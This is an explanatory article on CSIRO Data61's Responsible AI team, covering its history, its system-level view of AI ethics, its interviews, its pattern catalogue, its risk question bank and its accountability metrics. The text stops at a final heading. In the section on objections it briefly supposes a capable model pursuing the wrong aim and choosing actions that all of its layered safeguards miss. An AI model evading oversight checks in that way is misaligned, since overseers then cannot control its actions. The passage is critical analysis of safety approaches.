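# The Responsible AI science team at CSIRO's Data61 and its system-level approach

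## The team, its origins and its collaborators

The Responsible AI science team is a research group at CSIRO (the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation), Australia's national science agency. It studies responsible AI, which means developing and using AI so that people and society benefit and the risk of harm stays low. Qinghua Lu leads the team, which developed within a research programme that Liming Zhu directed from 2015 to 2025. Lu and Zhu both come from software engineering. Their main idea, which also comes from that field, is that responsible AI depends on how an organisation builds and runs a whole system, including ordinary software and human procedures, and only partly on the trained model inside it. Since about 2020 the team has used this idea to produce design catalogues, risk questionnaires and, more recently, designs for AI agents (systems in which a large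 model plans and carries out steps towards a goal).

For almost all of that time the team belonged to Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research arm, which CSIRO merged into a larger unit in 2026. Much of the team's way of working is older than Data61 and comes from a research centre that CSIRO absorbed in 2015.

### From NICTA to Data61

That centre was National ICT Australia (NICTA), which had worked on information technology since 2002. In May 2014 the Abbott government announced that it would stop funding NICTA after June 2016, and long takeover talks with CSIRO followed, according to *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026), a page by the CSIRO Staff Association, a union. NICTA was reluctant to merge and first looked for other funding, Information Age reported in *CSIRO NICTA merger goes ahead*. CSIRO had itself lost $115 million in funding over four years.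 In August 2015 CSIRO (2015) announced the new body, Data61, led by the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner. NICTA and CSIRO's Digital Productivity unit each brought about 350 staff.

NICTA's Software Systems Research Group was one of the groups that moved to Data61. In slides from May 2015, NICTA (2015) gave the group's aim as cost-effective dependable systems. Some members built single-machine systems on a trusted microkernel, a very small operating-system core. Others worked on distributed systems running on platforms nobody could fully trust, especially the commercial cloud. They approached the cloud from the point of view of its customers, who see little of what happens inside the machines they rent and control even less. They aimed for performance, reliability, availability and security together, and paid special attention to deploying, upgrading and reconfiguring systems.

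The team later took up a similar problem with AI. A company that builds a product on another firm's large language model is also trying to get dependable behaviour out of a component it cannot inspect or change.

### Cloud operations, blockchain and the turn to AI

Zhu earned a doctorate from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in 2007 and worked at NICTA from 2006 to 2015, part of that time as a research group leader, according to the CSIRO staff profile *Dr Liming Zhu*. Zhu's field is software architecture, which concerns the main parts of a system and how they connect. Zhu's early work included a reference architecture (a general template for designing particular systems) for exchanging data across Australia's lending industry. Bass, Weber and Zhu (2015) then wrote *DevOps* for software architects, about the practice of joining software development to day-to-day operation. The publications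 on CSIRO's *Process-Oriented Dependability* page cover research in this area on how to upgrade a running cloud system machine by machine without breaking it, undo a bad change, and spot trouble from logs.

The next research topic was blockchain. A 2016 paper by Xiwei Xu, Zhu and others treated the blockchain as a software connector, a part through which other parts of a system communicate. AI was a late addition to the research. On an older, undated UNSW profile, Zhu lists software engineering for machine learning as one of thirteen areas of expertise.

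Lu began doctoral studies at UNSW and NICTA in 2009 and worked from 2016 on the architecture of blockchain applications, she said in an interview for CSIRO's *AI you can trust, thanks to new reusable guidelines* (2022). Her projects included one for Australia's foreign affairs department and one on accrediting hydrogen. She and her colleagues wrote up what they learned as patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems, each with its context, benefits and drawbacks. By 2020 they had published patterns for blockchain-based digital identity, which CSIRO's *Architecture and Analytics Platforms* page lists, and had opened a patterns website that drew about a thousand visitors a month.

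In 2020 Lu's group ran an empirical study of responsible AI and came away thinking that the field lacked usable guidelines for the different people involved with an AI system, from developers to regulators. Lu took a proposal to CSIRO's Responsible Innovation Future Science Platform, an internal funding programme under Justine Lacey, and the project started in late 2021. The group planned to collect patterns for responsible AI, as it had done for blockchain. Lu also recruited social scientists to find out whether a given pattern makes users trust a system.

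The timing suited Data61. Jon Whittle had become its director in July 2020, and by May 2021 his new strategy had put up to seventy jobs at risk and closed seven research capabilities, according to the staff union's *Shock announcement puts nearly seventy Data 61 jobs on the block* (2021). The cuts included the team behind seL4, a secure microkernel. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported that Data61 told the team's members they would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. The same year's federal budget set aside $50 million for a national AI centre within Data61. Of the two lines of work in NICTA's 2015 slides, Data61 thus gave up the microkernel, while the people from the cloud side moved into AI with management's support.

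### Australia's eight principles

The team's work starts from a short government text that Data61 helped develop. In April 2019, CSIRO released a discussion paper on an ethics framework for AI, funded by the federal industry department (CSIRO, 2019). In the paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) proposed eight principles and asked the public whether they were the right ones. Neither Zhu nor Lu is among its eight authors.

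The government published its own eight on 7 November 2019. They are voluntary, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets them out roughly as follows:

- **Human, societal and environmental wellbeing:** AI systems should do good for individuals, society and the environment.
- **Human-centred values:** they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
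- **Fairness:** they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- **Privacy protection and security:** they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
- **Reliability and safety:** they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to tell when an AI system is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
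- **Contestability:** people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- **Accountability:** the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee the system.

Five of these carry over from the draft with changes of wording. The draft's other three principles required a system to produce a net benefit, do no harm and comply with the law. The government replaced them with wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety, and added security to the principle on privacy. The change suited software architects, who had been designing for reliability and security long before AI. The draft also came with a toolkit of measures, including risk assessments and best-practice guidelines, and its summary describes each measure in a sentence or two.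 Lu's team later wrote something like full versions of those two.

The principles have since become less prominent in Australian policy. In October 2025 the department published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, whose six practices update both the eight principles and a later voluntary safety standard. The department now describes the principles in the past tense.

### Units and people

Several overlapping names appear on the team's papers and web pages.

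- **Software and Computational Systems** was Zhu's whole programme, one of four in Data61. The undated UNSW profile gives it more than 200 people, working on everything from bioinformatics platforms to cybersecurity.
- **The Software Systems Research Group** has the same name as the old NICTA group, and Lu leads it. Slides from August 2025 by Lu, in *Software Systems Research Group*, put it at about 40 full-time scientists and engineers in five teams: Software Engineering for AI, Applied AI Systems, Trustworthy Processes, Architecture and Analytics Platform, and AI Diversity and Inclusion.
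- **The Software Engineering for AI team** is one of those five. Lu was already leading it in 2022.
- **The Responsible AI science team** is not among the five. In 2022 Lu led it alongside the Software Engineering for AI team, and it drew in people from other parts of CSIRO, so it looks more like a project that cuts across the organisation than a box on the chart.

The figure of 40 is therefore the size of the research group, whose work goes well beyond responsible AI. Claims about the team's own size are vaguer. Donnellan (2022), writing for CSIRO, called the team one of the country's largest groups of responsible AI researchers but gave no number. Lu also says in the slides that the group has six of the world's top 20 scientists in responsible AI, but does not name the ranking.

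Lu, Zhu, Xu, Whittle, Didar Zowghi and A. Jacquet wrote *Operationalizing Responsible AI at Scale* (2023), a three-page article in the computing profession's general magazine, and that list gives a fair idea of the team's core at the time. Like Zhu and Lu, Xu moved from cloud upgrades to blockchain and then to patterns for AI. Zowghi leads the work on diversity and inclusion in AI and, in Donnellan's article, stressed that such a project has to attend to the social side. Whittle, a specialist in software engineering and human-computer interaction, kept co-writing the team's papers while running Data61.

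Zhenchang Xing works more closely on user interfaces. One of his papers with Lu and Zhu presents a method for reconstructing a user's actions from a screen recording, and another presents a method for detecting deceptive designs in mobile apps. S. U. Lee is first author of the team's question bank for assessing AI risk, and Yue Liu is first author of its catalogue of design patterns for agents. Cathy Robinson, who is outside the software engineering core, works on designing AI together with Indigenous communities. Robinson argued in 2022 that technology alone cannot make AI responsible, because people's trust in AI also depends on things unrelated to any particular system.

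### Cuts, a merger and the position in 2026

In March 2024 Data61's leaders told staff that a funding shortfall could shrink its operations by up to 20 per cent. According to the CSIRO Staff Association, CSIRO then denied for months that it planned job cuts there, before acknowledging in November 2025 that 120 jobs had gone since July 2024. The union later obtained a breakdown that lists 59 resignations, 42 expired fixed-term contracts, seven retirements and ten casual staff. By job title, the largest category was early-career research posts, with 28. The union has an interest in the matter, and a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm the total to InnovationAus. The breakdown is by site and job title, so it doesn't show how many people Lu's group lost.

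These losses were separate from the 300 to 350 research jobs that CSIRO said in November 2025 it might cut. The four units CSIRO named for those cuts account for the full 300 to 350, and Data61 is not one of them.

Whittle left on 14 November 2025 and Zhu became acting director, as Information Age reported in *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit*. An internal email about the departure credited Whittle with building Australia's largest responsible AI team. Zhu's CSIRO profile lists him as Research Unit Director for 2025–2026 and now describes him as a research director and former head of Data61. In May 2026 CSIRO (2026) announced that Data61 and its manufacturing research unit would combine into a unit called CSIRO Technology, and that the Data61 name would be phased out. Zhu's time in charge probably ended with this merger.

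More cuts may follow. According to a Canberra Times interview reprinted in the CSIRO Staff Association's *Job security fears flare at CSIRO* (2026), staff had heard in July 2026 that up to 140 roles in the new unit could be at risk. CSIRO's chief executive, Doug Hilton, said that no decision had been made but did not rule out cuts. He also named AI as an area where the merged unit's skills could matter most. CSIRO has continued to publish on the team's research theme since the brand ended. Its *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (2026), filed under Technology in August, argues that technical fixes are not enough, a message that fits the team's first project.

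### Collaborators, advisory posts and audience

The team's oldest outside partners are software architects. Len Bass and Ingo Weber, Zhu's co-authors on the 2015 DevOps book and on much of the cloud research, wrote the 2025 textbook *Engineering AI Systems* with Lu and Zhu. Rick Kazman, who helped develop standard methods for evaluating software architectures, worked with them on a method for evaluating the architecture of AI agents. More recent partners include Ahmed Hassan of Queen's University in Canada and David Lo of Singapore Management University. In Adelaide, the team works with the Responsible AI Research Centre, which Lu's slides list as a project with the South Australian government and the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML). Zhu is on the centre's leadership team, and Boming Xia, a co-author of the question bank, is now based there.

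Both leaders also hold international advisory posts. Lu is the only Australian among the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where she leads the working group on security, systems and environmental implications, according to CSIRO's page *Dr Qinghua Lu*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists her as a research director, but her CSIRO title is group leader and senior principal research scientist. Zhu represented Australia on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of scientific evidence for policymakers, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The appointments are good evidence of the leaders' standing, but little evidence of whether the team's methods work.

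The team publishes mostly in software engineering venues. Qinghua Lu's profile on a research conference website lists her year after year at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's main meeting, and at smaller conferences on AI engineering (CAIN), software architecture (ICSA) and AI-powered software (AIware). That website mainly serves software engineering, so it would miss work that appeared elsewhere. But of the fifteen selected works on Lu's CSIRO profile, only one appeared at a general AI conference, a paper on personalising models that many parties train without pooling their data. Zhu gave a keynote at ICSE in 2023 and Lu gave one in 2026.

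Lu also helps run these meetings. She chairs the steering committee of RAIE, a workshop on responsible AI engineering, and with Zhu, Lo and Hassan she co-chairs AGENT, a workshop on engineering AI agents that met alongside ICSE in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. To some extent the team is assembling its own audience of people who design, build and maintain software and who mostly take the AI model as given. Researchers who train models or study why they misbehave are much less likely to come across the work or review it. Software engineering reviewers readily accept a well-organised catalogue or a reference design as a contribution in itself, while machine learning reviewers are more likely to ask for a measured improvement on a benchmark.

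## Why the team treats responsible AI as a property of whole systems

The team uses "AI system" to mean a complete piece of software in use. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, define it as AI components, such as a trained model and its data, together with non-AI components, such as user interfaces. The system's capabilities also depend on its setting, including the tools it can access and the people who use it. In their example of a self-parking car, a model that recognises objects well is not enough to make the car safe, because the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles. Elsewhere the team also counts the organisation's own procedures as part of the system.

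Ethics principles, such as Australia's eight, describe what a system should respect but not how to build it. Model-level fairness work starts from a formula for fairness and adjusts the data, training or outputs until the model satisfies it. Model alignment aims to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend. The team treats a fair or well-aligned model as one useful part of a system, and holds that the model's effect on people depends on the rest of the system.

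### A fair model in an unfair service

Suppose a lender uses a model to screen loan applications. Its analysts test the model for equal opportunity, a common statistical definition of fairness: among people who would in fact repay, the model has to approve the same share of each group. Write Y = 1 for "would repay", Ŷ = 1 for "approved" and A for the applicant's group. The test is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

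On carefully checked historical records the model approves 80% of good payers in both groups, so it passes.

Now 1,000 good payers from each group apply through the lender's website. Those in group a fill in the form without trouble, and 800 of them get loans. Many people in group b have several casual jobs and apply on their phones. The form works badly on phones, and 100 people in the group give up. The form also has room for only one employer, so the recorded income is too low for 300 of the 900 who finish. The model approves 40% of those 300 and 80% of the other 600, which makes 120 + 480 = 600 loans. The service has therefore given loans to 80% of the good payers in group a and 60% of those in group b, even though the model passed its test.

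Repeating the test on the historical records would find nothing wrong. Live data would not help much either, since the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the 100 who gave up left no application to study. An appeal would let refused applicants point out the missing income, and several similar appeals would lead staff to the faulty form. The lender can add a second income field, make the form work on phones and offer a way to appeal, all without changing the model.

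In *Connecting principles and practice*, an opinion piece for business readers, Liming Zhu uses debt collection to make a related point about scale. People who send collection letters by hand work slowly, which limits the harm they can do. An automated service may make mistakes at a lower rate but still harm far more people.

### The four premises

The team argues for this view in Zhu, Xu and colleagues' book chapter *AI and Ethics* (2021) and Lu, Zhu and colleagues' research plan *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022). The argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

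The first reason is that ethics principles are too abstract to build from. Governments, companies and research bodies had issued nearly a hundred sets of them by 2021, yet a developer who reads that AI should benefit society still doesn't know what to build or test. Outside CSIRO, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) supports this. Researchers in Gothenburg interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and found that practical frameworks were still missing. But Zhu and colleagues themselves mention that AI, unlike medicine, also lacks professional norms and established ways to hold practitioners legally accountable, which more detailed guidance won't supply.

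The team also argues that model-level research mainly covers principles that can be expressed mathematically, especially privacy and fairness. Lu and colleagues reviewed 159 studies that offered concrete solutions, and judged that tools from companies such as Google and Microsoft worked mostly on algorithms. That description was fair in 2021 and 2022, but it fits less well now that developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and pay people to attack the models before release, since neither practice needs a formal definition of an ethical principle. By 2024, Xia and colleagues were themselves listing ethical decision-making among the things to test in a general-purpose model.

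The third premise is that harm can arise at any stage of a system's life and in parts that contain no AI, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Responsible-AI-by-Design*. The loan service shows how, and few people would deny that such harm happens. How often it happens matters more for deciding where to put effort, but the team reasons from examples rather than a count of failures by cause. If most serious harm came from models, model-level work would still deserve most of the attention. It is also a little odd that Xia and colleagues call the integration of AI and non-AI components critical but leave it outside the scope of their framework.

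Finally, the team holds that software engineering already has methods for qualities that cut across a system. Security, for example, can't be confined to one file, so architects set security requirements early, choose known designs that meet them, and test and monitor the result. Zhu and colleagues treat five of the eight principles, including fairness and reliability, as similar to such qualities. They treat the other three, transparency, contestability and accountability, as matters of governance that require particular functions, such as a way to challenge a decision. An engineer can specify, build and test an appeal button, but whether anyone competent reads the appeals depends on staffing.

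Zhu stated this last premise most boldly in *Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI*, a keynote at ICSE in Melbourne in May 2023. In the roadmap, Lu and colleagues accept that responsible AI also needs social scientists and other specialists, but they believe software engineers are the "key force" because society finally receives a system. This doesn't follow, since architects aren't the key force in medicine even though patients are treated in the buildings they design.

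The methods also fit worst where AI differs most from other software. Developers need a stated requirement to check a quality against, and Zhu and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify every goal, side effect and constraint for an autonomous system. In an abstract for ESEC/FSE, another software engineering conference, a researcher gave the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians at a crossing. That requirement applies to the whole car and is too general for analysing the safety of any one component. The chapter recommends that developers combine many mechanisms and keep monitoring the system after release, because no mechanism can guarantee a good outcome by itself. This is sensible, but it can only reduce the risk of a bad outcome.

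Zhu and colleagues tried their approach on one of their own projects, a model that predicts crop yields from satellite and farm data. They examined trustworthiness, meaning how well the system meets the principles, separately from trust, meaning a person's estimate of the probability that the system will behave as that person prefers. The two did not always match. The farmers found the privacy technology hard to follow but trusted the project team, and it helped that their data never left a local server. The developers had checked fairness in the data, the algorithm and the model but had not explained any of this to the farmers. A farmer could withdraw and have the data deleted, but the model already trained on it would not change straight away. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed any of this. However, this was a single case, and they reviewed it after the fact.

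### The interview study

The team turned to its own colleagues for broader evidence. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), presented at ICSE in May 2022, reports interviews with 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. About a quarter of the interviewees were women, and twelve led a team or group. The team recruited them through a call for participants and recommendations from earlier interviewees, and stopped once new interviews added no new perspectives.

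Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe the method more fully in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*. Each interviewee received a summary of the eight principles beforehand and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. The interviewers then asked how each principle had come up, what the person had done about it and which tools would have helped. The median interview lasted about 37 minutes. Three interviewers, with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and ethics, analysed the transcripts independently and cross-checked the results. They coded comments both by the eight principles and by categories they drew from the transcripts.

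| Principle | Interviews in which it came up (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

Fairness, for which companies had already built many toolkits, came up in fewer than half of the interviews. Contestability, the principle that calls for the appeal the loan service lacked, came up in eight interviews.

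Lu and colleagues drew thirteen findings from the interviews. Projects tended to assess ethical risk only once, even when the system would keep learning afterwards. They either left out ethical requirements or stated them as general aims that nobody could verify. One interviewee, for instance, described feeling good about a grass-yield project because it would help the environment. Few projects had addressed the principles in the system's architecture. Interviewees wanted to monitor systems after release but had little guidance on how.

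All 21 interviewees worked for the team's own employer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the opinions may not represent the whole field, but believe the study generalises to most AI development teams. That is a stretch, because they report that most of the interviewees worked on research projects and concentrated on models. It is therefore unsurprising that the interviewees had done little architecture and that only some mentioned the wider system. Engineers who run a live service at a bank might have answered quite differently. The interviewers also handed out the principles before asking about them, so the counts can't show whether anyone would have thought in those terms unprompted. The study is decent evidence that research groups lacked procedures for applying the principles, which supports the first premise, but it did not test whether system-level procedures reduce harm.

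### Trade-offs between principles

The interviews revealed more about what happens when principles conflict. One interviewee restricted the variation in the data to make a signal easier to find, which Sanderson and colleagues interpreted as a conflict between reliability and fairness. Another pointed out that aggregating records protects privacy but makes the data less useful. A third had sometimes accepted slightly lower performance for a model whose reasoning was easier to explain.

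In many of these cases the project chose one principle over the others. Sanderson and colleagues contrast this with a process in which stakeholders weigh value and risk together. Sometimes a different architecture eases the conflict. Federated learning, for example, lets several institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. But often the conflict remains and someone has to give something up. The lender, for instance, needs to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to run its fairness test, and some applicants will object to being asked.

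The team returned to the tensions between responsible AI principles in two papers. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists ten tensions and other interactions. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of handling them and thought it unlikely that any one would suit every organisation. They proposed that developers look for tensions early, weight each principle, and then justify and document the choice.

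### Similar views from outside

Other researchers reached a similar position without starting from software architecture. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes evaluating safety in three layers, each adding more of the context in which people use a system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email looks like ordinary email, and the harmful part is usually the page it links to, which the model never processes, so a developer would have to stop a model from writing any emails to stop it from writing phishing emails.

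Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, which are much of what the CSIRO team works on. The team wants to add safeguards to the product and the organisation that runs it, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on defences further downstream, such as email scanners that work whoever or whatever wrote the message. They allow exceptions, including sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right, and it is compatible with the team's definitions, since the model is one of the system's components.

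### Two objections

A harder problem arises if a very capable model pursues the wrong aim. Each check around the model covers the routes its designers thought of, but a model that plans well can look for others, and adding more checks doesn't change its aim. It might also do damage during testing, before there is a product to safeguard. Korzekwa (2023) makes a related point about regulation in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, arguing that many policy proposals fail to confront what it takes to create powerful AI safely.

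Zhu's 2026 article *AI Alignment* comes closest to a reply from the team. Zhu accepts that rules cannot foresee every route and that a supervising AI can also be wrong, and so recommends several kinds of safeguard plus human approval for critical steps. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. But a model searching for a way through will pick the actions that all three miss, so the calculation no longer holds. Zhu's approach therefore works much better against ordinary mistakes than against the case in the objection.

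The other objection is that a company can tick off political choices on an engineering checklist and treat them as settled. The lender's analysts chose to give good payers in each group an equal chance of approval, when they could have chosen equal overall approval rates across groups. Somebody also decided how many wrongful refusals were acceptable, and that a machine should screen applicants at all.

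Zhu partly agrees, warning in the opinion piece that popular checklists can create a false sense of progress. Zhu prefers patterns because they record drawbacks as well as benefits. That answers the worry about bad checklists, but not the one about who gets to decide. In the interview paper, Lu and colleagues come closer to addressing the second worry. They want stakeholders to make the final call on values and risk, and they count whether to use AI at all as a design decision. Their roadmap adds advocacy groups and concerned members of the public to the people to consult. Even so, the lender would run the consultation and could overrule the applicants after hearing them. The roadmap also calls for regulation and independent audits, which could limit the lender's freedom to do that, but a software team can't create either.

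## From ethics principles to patterns, questions and metrics

The team has built three main tools for organisations that want to apply ethics principles. The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue lists actions an organisation can take, the Question Bank helps it identify its risks, and a metrics catalogue lists measurements it can record. The team assembled all three mostly from existing recommendations by companies, governments and other researchers.

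### Making the Pattern Catalogue

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found the patterns in their *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* through a multivocal literature review, which covers practitioners' writing as well as academic papers. Practitioners' writing is important for finding patterns because companies often release a tool or guideline without publishing a paper about it.

The reviewers looked for titles that combined the ideas of AI, responsibility and a solution. For responsibility, they used words from Australia's eight principles, such as "fairness" and "contestability", and related terms like "trustworthy". For a solution, they used words such as "practice", "architecture" and "toolkit". They searched four academic libraries and Google Scholar for work up to the end of July 2022, and went through the first ten pages of ordinary Google results.

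The reviewers started the academic search with the most-cited paper on responsible AI in general, and the most-cited paper on each principle, from each of the five sources. That gave them at most 45 papers, and they followed citations from these to find others. They ended up with 205 academic items and 69 practitioner items. The practitioner count understates the material because they grouped those sources by company, so Microsoft's 13 tools, for example, count as one item.

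The reviewers excluded work that discussed only principles or dealt only with algorithms. The catalogue therefore contains little model-level work, but this isn't evidence that the useful solutions are found at other levels. Solutions also didn't need a record of success to be included. For example, a few papers used federated learning to protect privacy, and "federated learner" became a pattern.

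The paper describes 55 patterns in three groups:

- 24 governance patterns, split evenly between whole industries (such as certification), single organisations (such as an ethics committee) and project teams (such as involving stakeholders throughout)
- 17 process patterns, which follow development from requirements to operation and begin with checking whether the product needs AI at all
- 14 product patterns, which are parts that an architect builds into the system, such as a switch that lets the user turn the AI off

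Lu, Zhu and colleagues published the paper in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024. The patterns also make up the second part of the 2023 book *Responsible AI*, which Lu and Zhu wrote with Whittle and Xu. The website, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, now also includes patterns for how people interact with AI and for individual principles. It also maps the catalogue to the EU's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

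### Three patterns and their drawbacks

Every entry on the website follows a template. It opens with a summary, the type of pattern, its intended users, the people it affects and the relevant principles. It then describes the context, problem, solution, consequences (both benefits and drawbacks), related patterns and known uses. The three patterns below come from different groups.

**Risk assessment (governance).** AI systems can fail in ways that hurt people, and the law on them is still young, so managers need a way to judge the risks. In CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, an organisation extends its existing IT risk process or designs a new one. Managers work out the process with developers, the risk committee and likely buyers, and use concrete metrics to score the risks. This gives them oversight and shows where they need controls. The drawbacks are that the ratings can be subjective, organisations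 often do the assessment only once, and assessing risks can take time away from reducing them.

**Multi-level co-versioning** is a process pattern in which developers record which versions of an AI product's parts were running together, including the training data, the model, the settings and the ordinary software around them. Several parts can change at once, so developers keep these records throughout development to trace a fault to its source. Collecting and documenting this information costs extra. Known uses include commercial tools for tracking versions of models and data, though these mostly cover how developers produce the AI component and cover less of the product around it.

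**Ethical black box (product).** This pattern copies the flight recorder. The system continuously records its sensor data, its internal state, its own and its operator's decisions, and their effects, with times and locations. Investigators can then work out the cause of an accident or near miss. The difficulty is choosing what to record and where to keep it. The known use that Lu and colleagues cite is a research project that aims to build such a recorder for social robots.

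The known uses vary a lot as evidence. Lu and colleagues cite a missile launch system from 1962 and Boeing's aircraft for fault tree analysis, which traces how small failures combine into a large one. For a registry that rewards ethical behaviour by AI systems, they cite a scheme for rewarding open science. These examples show that people have used similar ideas, sometimes for decades, but in quite different settings. The risk assessment entry also lists an international standard that was still in development.

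### The Question Bank

A manager who doesn't yet know a project's problems will struggle to choose among 55 patterns, so the Question Bank is meant to come first. In *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) condensed 382 questions from five existing frameworks to 293. The frameworks came from the EU, the Canadian government, the state of New South Wales (NSW), Microsoft and the US standards agency NIST.

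The bank sorts the questions by ethics principle, then into 31 themes and 68 sub-themes. Each question also has one of three levels, depending on who should answer it. For transparency, for example, an executive answers whether all users can understand what the system produces. A senior manager answers whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start. A developer answers whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job.

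The assessor doesn't have to ask all 293 questions. They pick the relevant principles and begin each theme with its top-level question, then either ask the more detailed questions or move on to the next theme. This saves time, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the answer to each top-level question. An executive who wrongly believes that users understand the system may lead the assessor to skip the questions that would have exposed the problem.

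The number of questions varies by principle because the source frameworks covered the principles unevenly. Wellbeing has 71 questions, while contestability has four, which come from only two of the five frameworks. A lender could work through the entire question bank and find very little on whether refused applicants can appeal.

Lee and colleagues tried the first version on eight AI projects at a national research organisation in January and February 2023. A risk assessor interviewed up to four people from each project for about an hour and a half, with one or two observers. Some projects showed high risks in privacy, reliability and transparency, while most scored low on contestability. The contestability scores are hard to interpret because the bank had only four questions on the subject. Participants found the questions useful for spotting risks but said some didn't apply to their project's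 stage.

Users had complained about the questions' relevance and never about having too few, so the changes in later versions make sense. The next version, *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), addressed this by linking questions to stages of a system's life. Its January 2025 revision had 245 questions. The total had fallen, but the number on accountability rose from 36 to 57, or from about 12% to 23% of the bank. In the 2026 version for *ACM Computing Surveys*, Lee and colleagues tag questions by role and life stage, put more weight on evidence, and map the bank to leading frameworks and regulations such as the EU's AI Act.

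### Metrics for accountability

In a second trial of the first question bank, developers of a prototype chatbot for risk assessment wanted to use the questions but found no concrete metrics for scoring the answers. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) began to develop such metrics in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, starting with a single principle, accountability. They chose it because earlier catalogues of AI metrics mostly covered measures of models, such as accuracy or bias, and had little on who is accountable for a system.

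They reviewed 40 academic and 24 practitioner sources and divided accountability into three parts. Responsibility settles who answers for what. Auditability means that someone can check decisions against evidence. Redressability means that people who suffer harm can get a remedy. Across these parts they set out eleven process metrics, each about something an organisation should do. Resource metrics cover what helps it do so, and product metrics cover what the work leaves behind. Some examples:

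| Part of accountability | Process metric | Resource metric | Product metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Clear roles and responsibilities | Laws, standards and guidelines | Contracts and position descriptions |
| Auditability | System history and logging | Audit guidelines and documentation tools | Version records and automatic logs |
| Redressability | Incident reporting and response | Incident management tools | Incident records and a reporting feature for users |

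Xia and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics are mainly yes-or-no checks, which can miss differences in how well an organisation does something. For example, a committee that meets every week and one that has never met could both count as a yes. Xia and colleagues also list points to consider under each metric, such as whether a governance committee includes senior leaders and people from different fields. These points help a careful assessor more than the yes-or-no answer does.

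### Accountability in a hospital triage system

Suppose a hospital uses AI to help triage patients in its emergency department. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and bedside equipment sends the vital signs. A model then suggests an urgency category from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait), which the nurse accepts or changes. If a patient waits too long, the hospital should be able to find out what happened and who is accountable.

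An assessor begins with a question from the first Question Bank, asking whether the hospital has set up ways to trace and log what the system does and what results from it. The project manager replies that the software stores every category the model suggests. The assessor then asks another question in the same theme, whether an independent person could audit the system. The answer is no, because the software doesn't store the readings that reached the model or show whether the nurse changed the category.

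To fix this, the hospital chooses the black box pattern. For each patient it now records the readings, the model version, the suggestion, the nurse's decision and the waiting time. It also adopts a second pattern, CSIRO's *Role-Level Accountability Contract*, a document that sets out each person's or organisation's responsibilities at each stage of the system's life. The supplier becomes accountable for the model and its data feed, and the clinical director for how staff use the suggestions. Lu and colleagues warn that such contracts can create stress for employees. This could be harmful in a hospital, because a nurse who expects blame for overruling the model may stop overruling it.

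The matching process metric is system history and logging. The hospital can record a yes, because it logs what nurses enter, how the system responds, any incidents and any changes to the settings. Its logging tools count under resources and the log itself under products. An assessor could also check the records of 200 patients and find, say, that 188 (94%) are complete. The hospital would learn much more from that figure, but the catalogue's check is yes-or-no, so the assessor would have to add it.

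Now a man with chest pain gets a category 4 and waits three hours. The log shows that his oxygen reading never reached the model, because an update two days earlier had broken the connection to the bedside equipment. Without the log, staff might have blamed the nurse. The supplier repairs the connection, and the hospital searches the log for other patients with missing readings.

The assessor can reasonably conclude that the hospital can reconstruct its triage decisions and that named people are accountable for them, but not that triage has become safer. The hospital would get a yes on every metric even if it put 30 in every 1,000 seriously ill patients in too low a category both before and after the changes. To find out whether triage is safer, it would have to track what happens to patients and compare the rates.

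### Investors and governments

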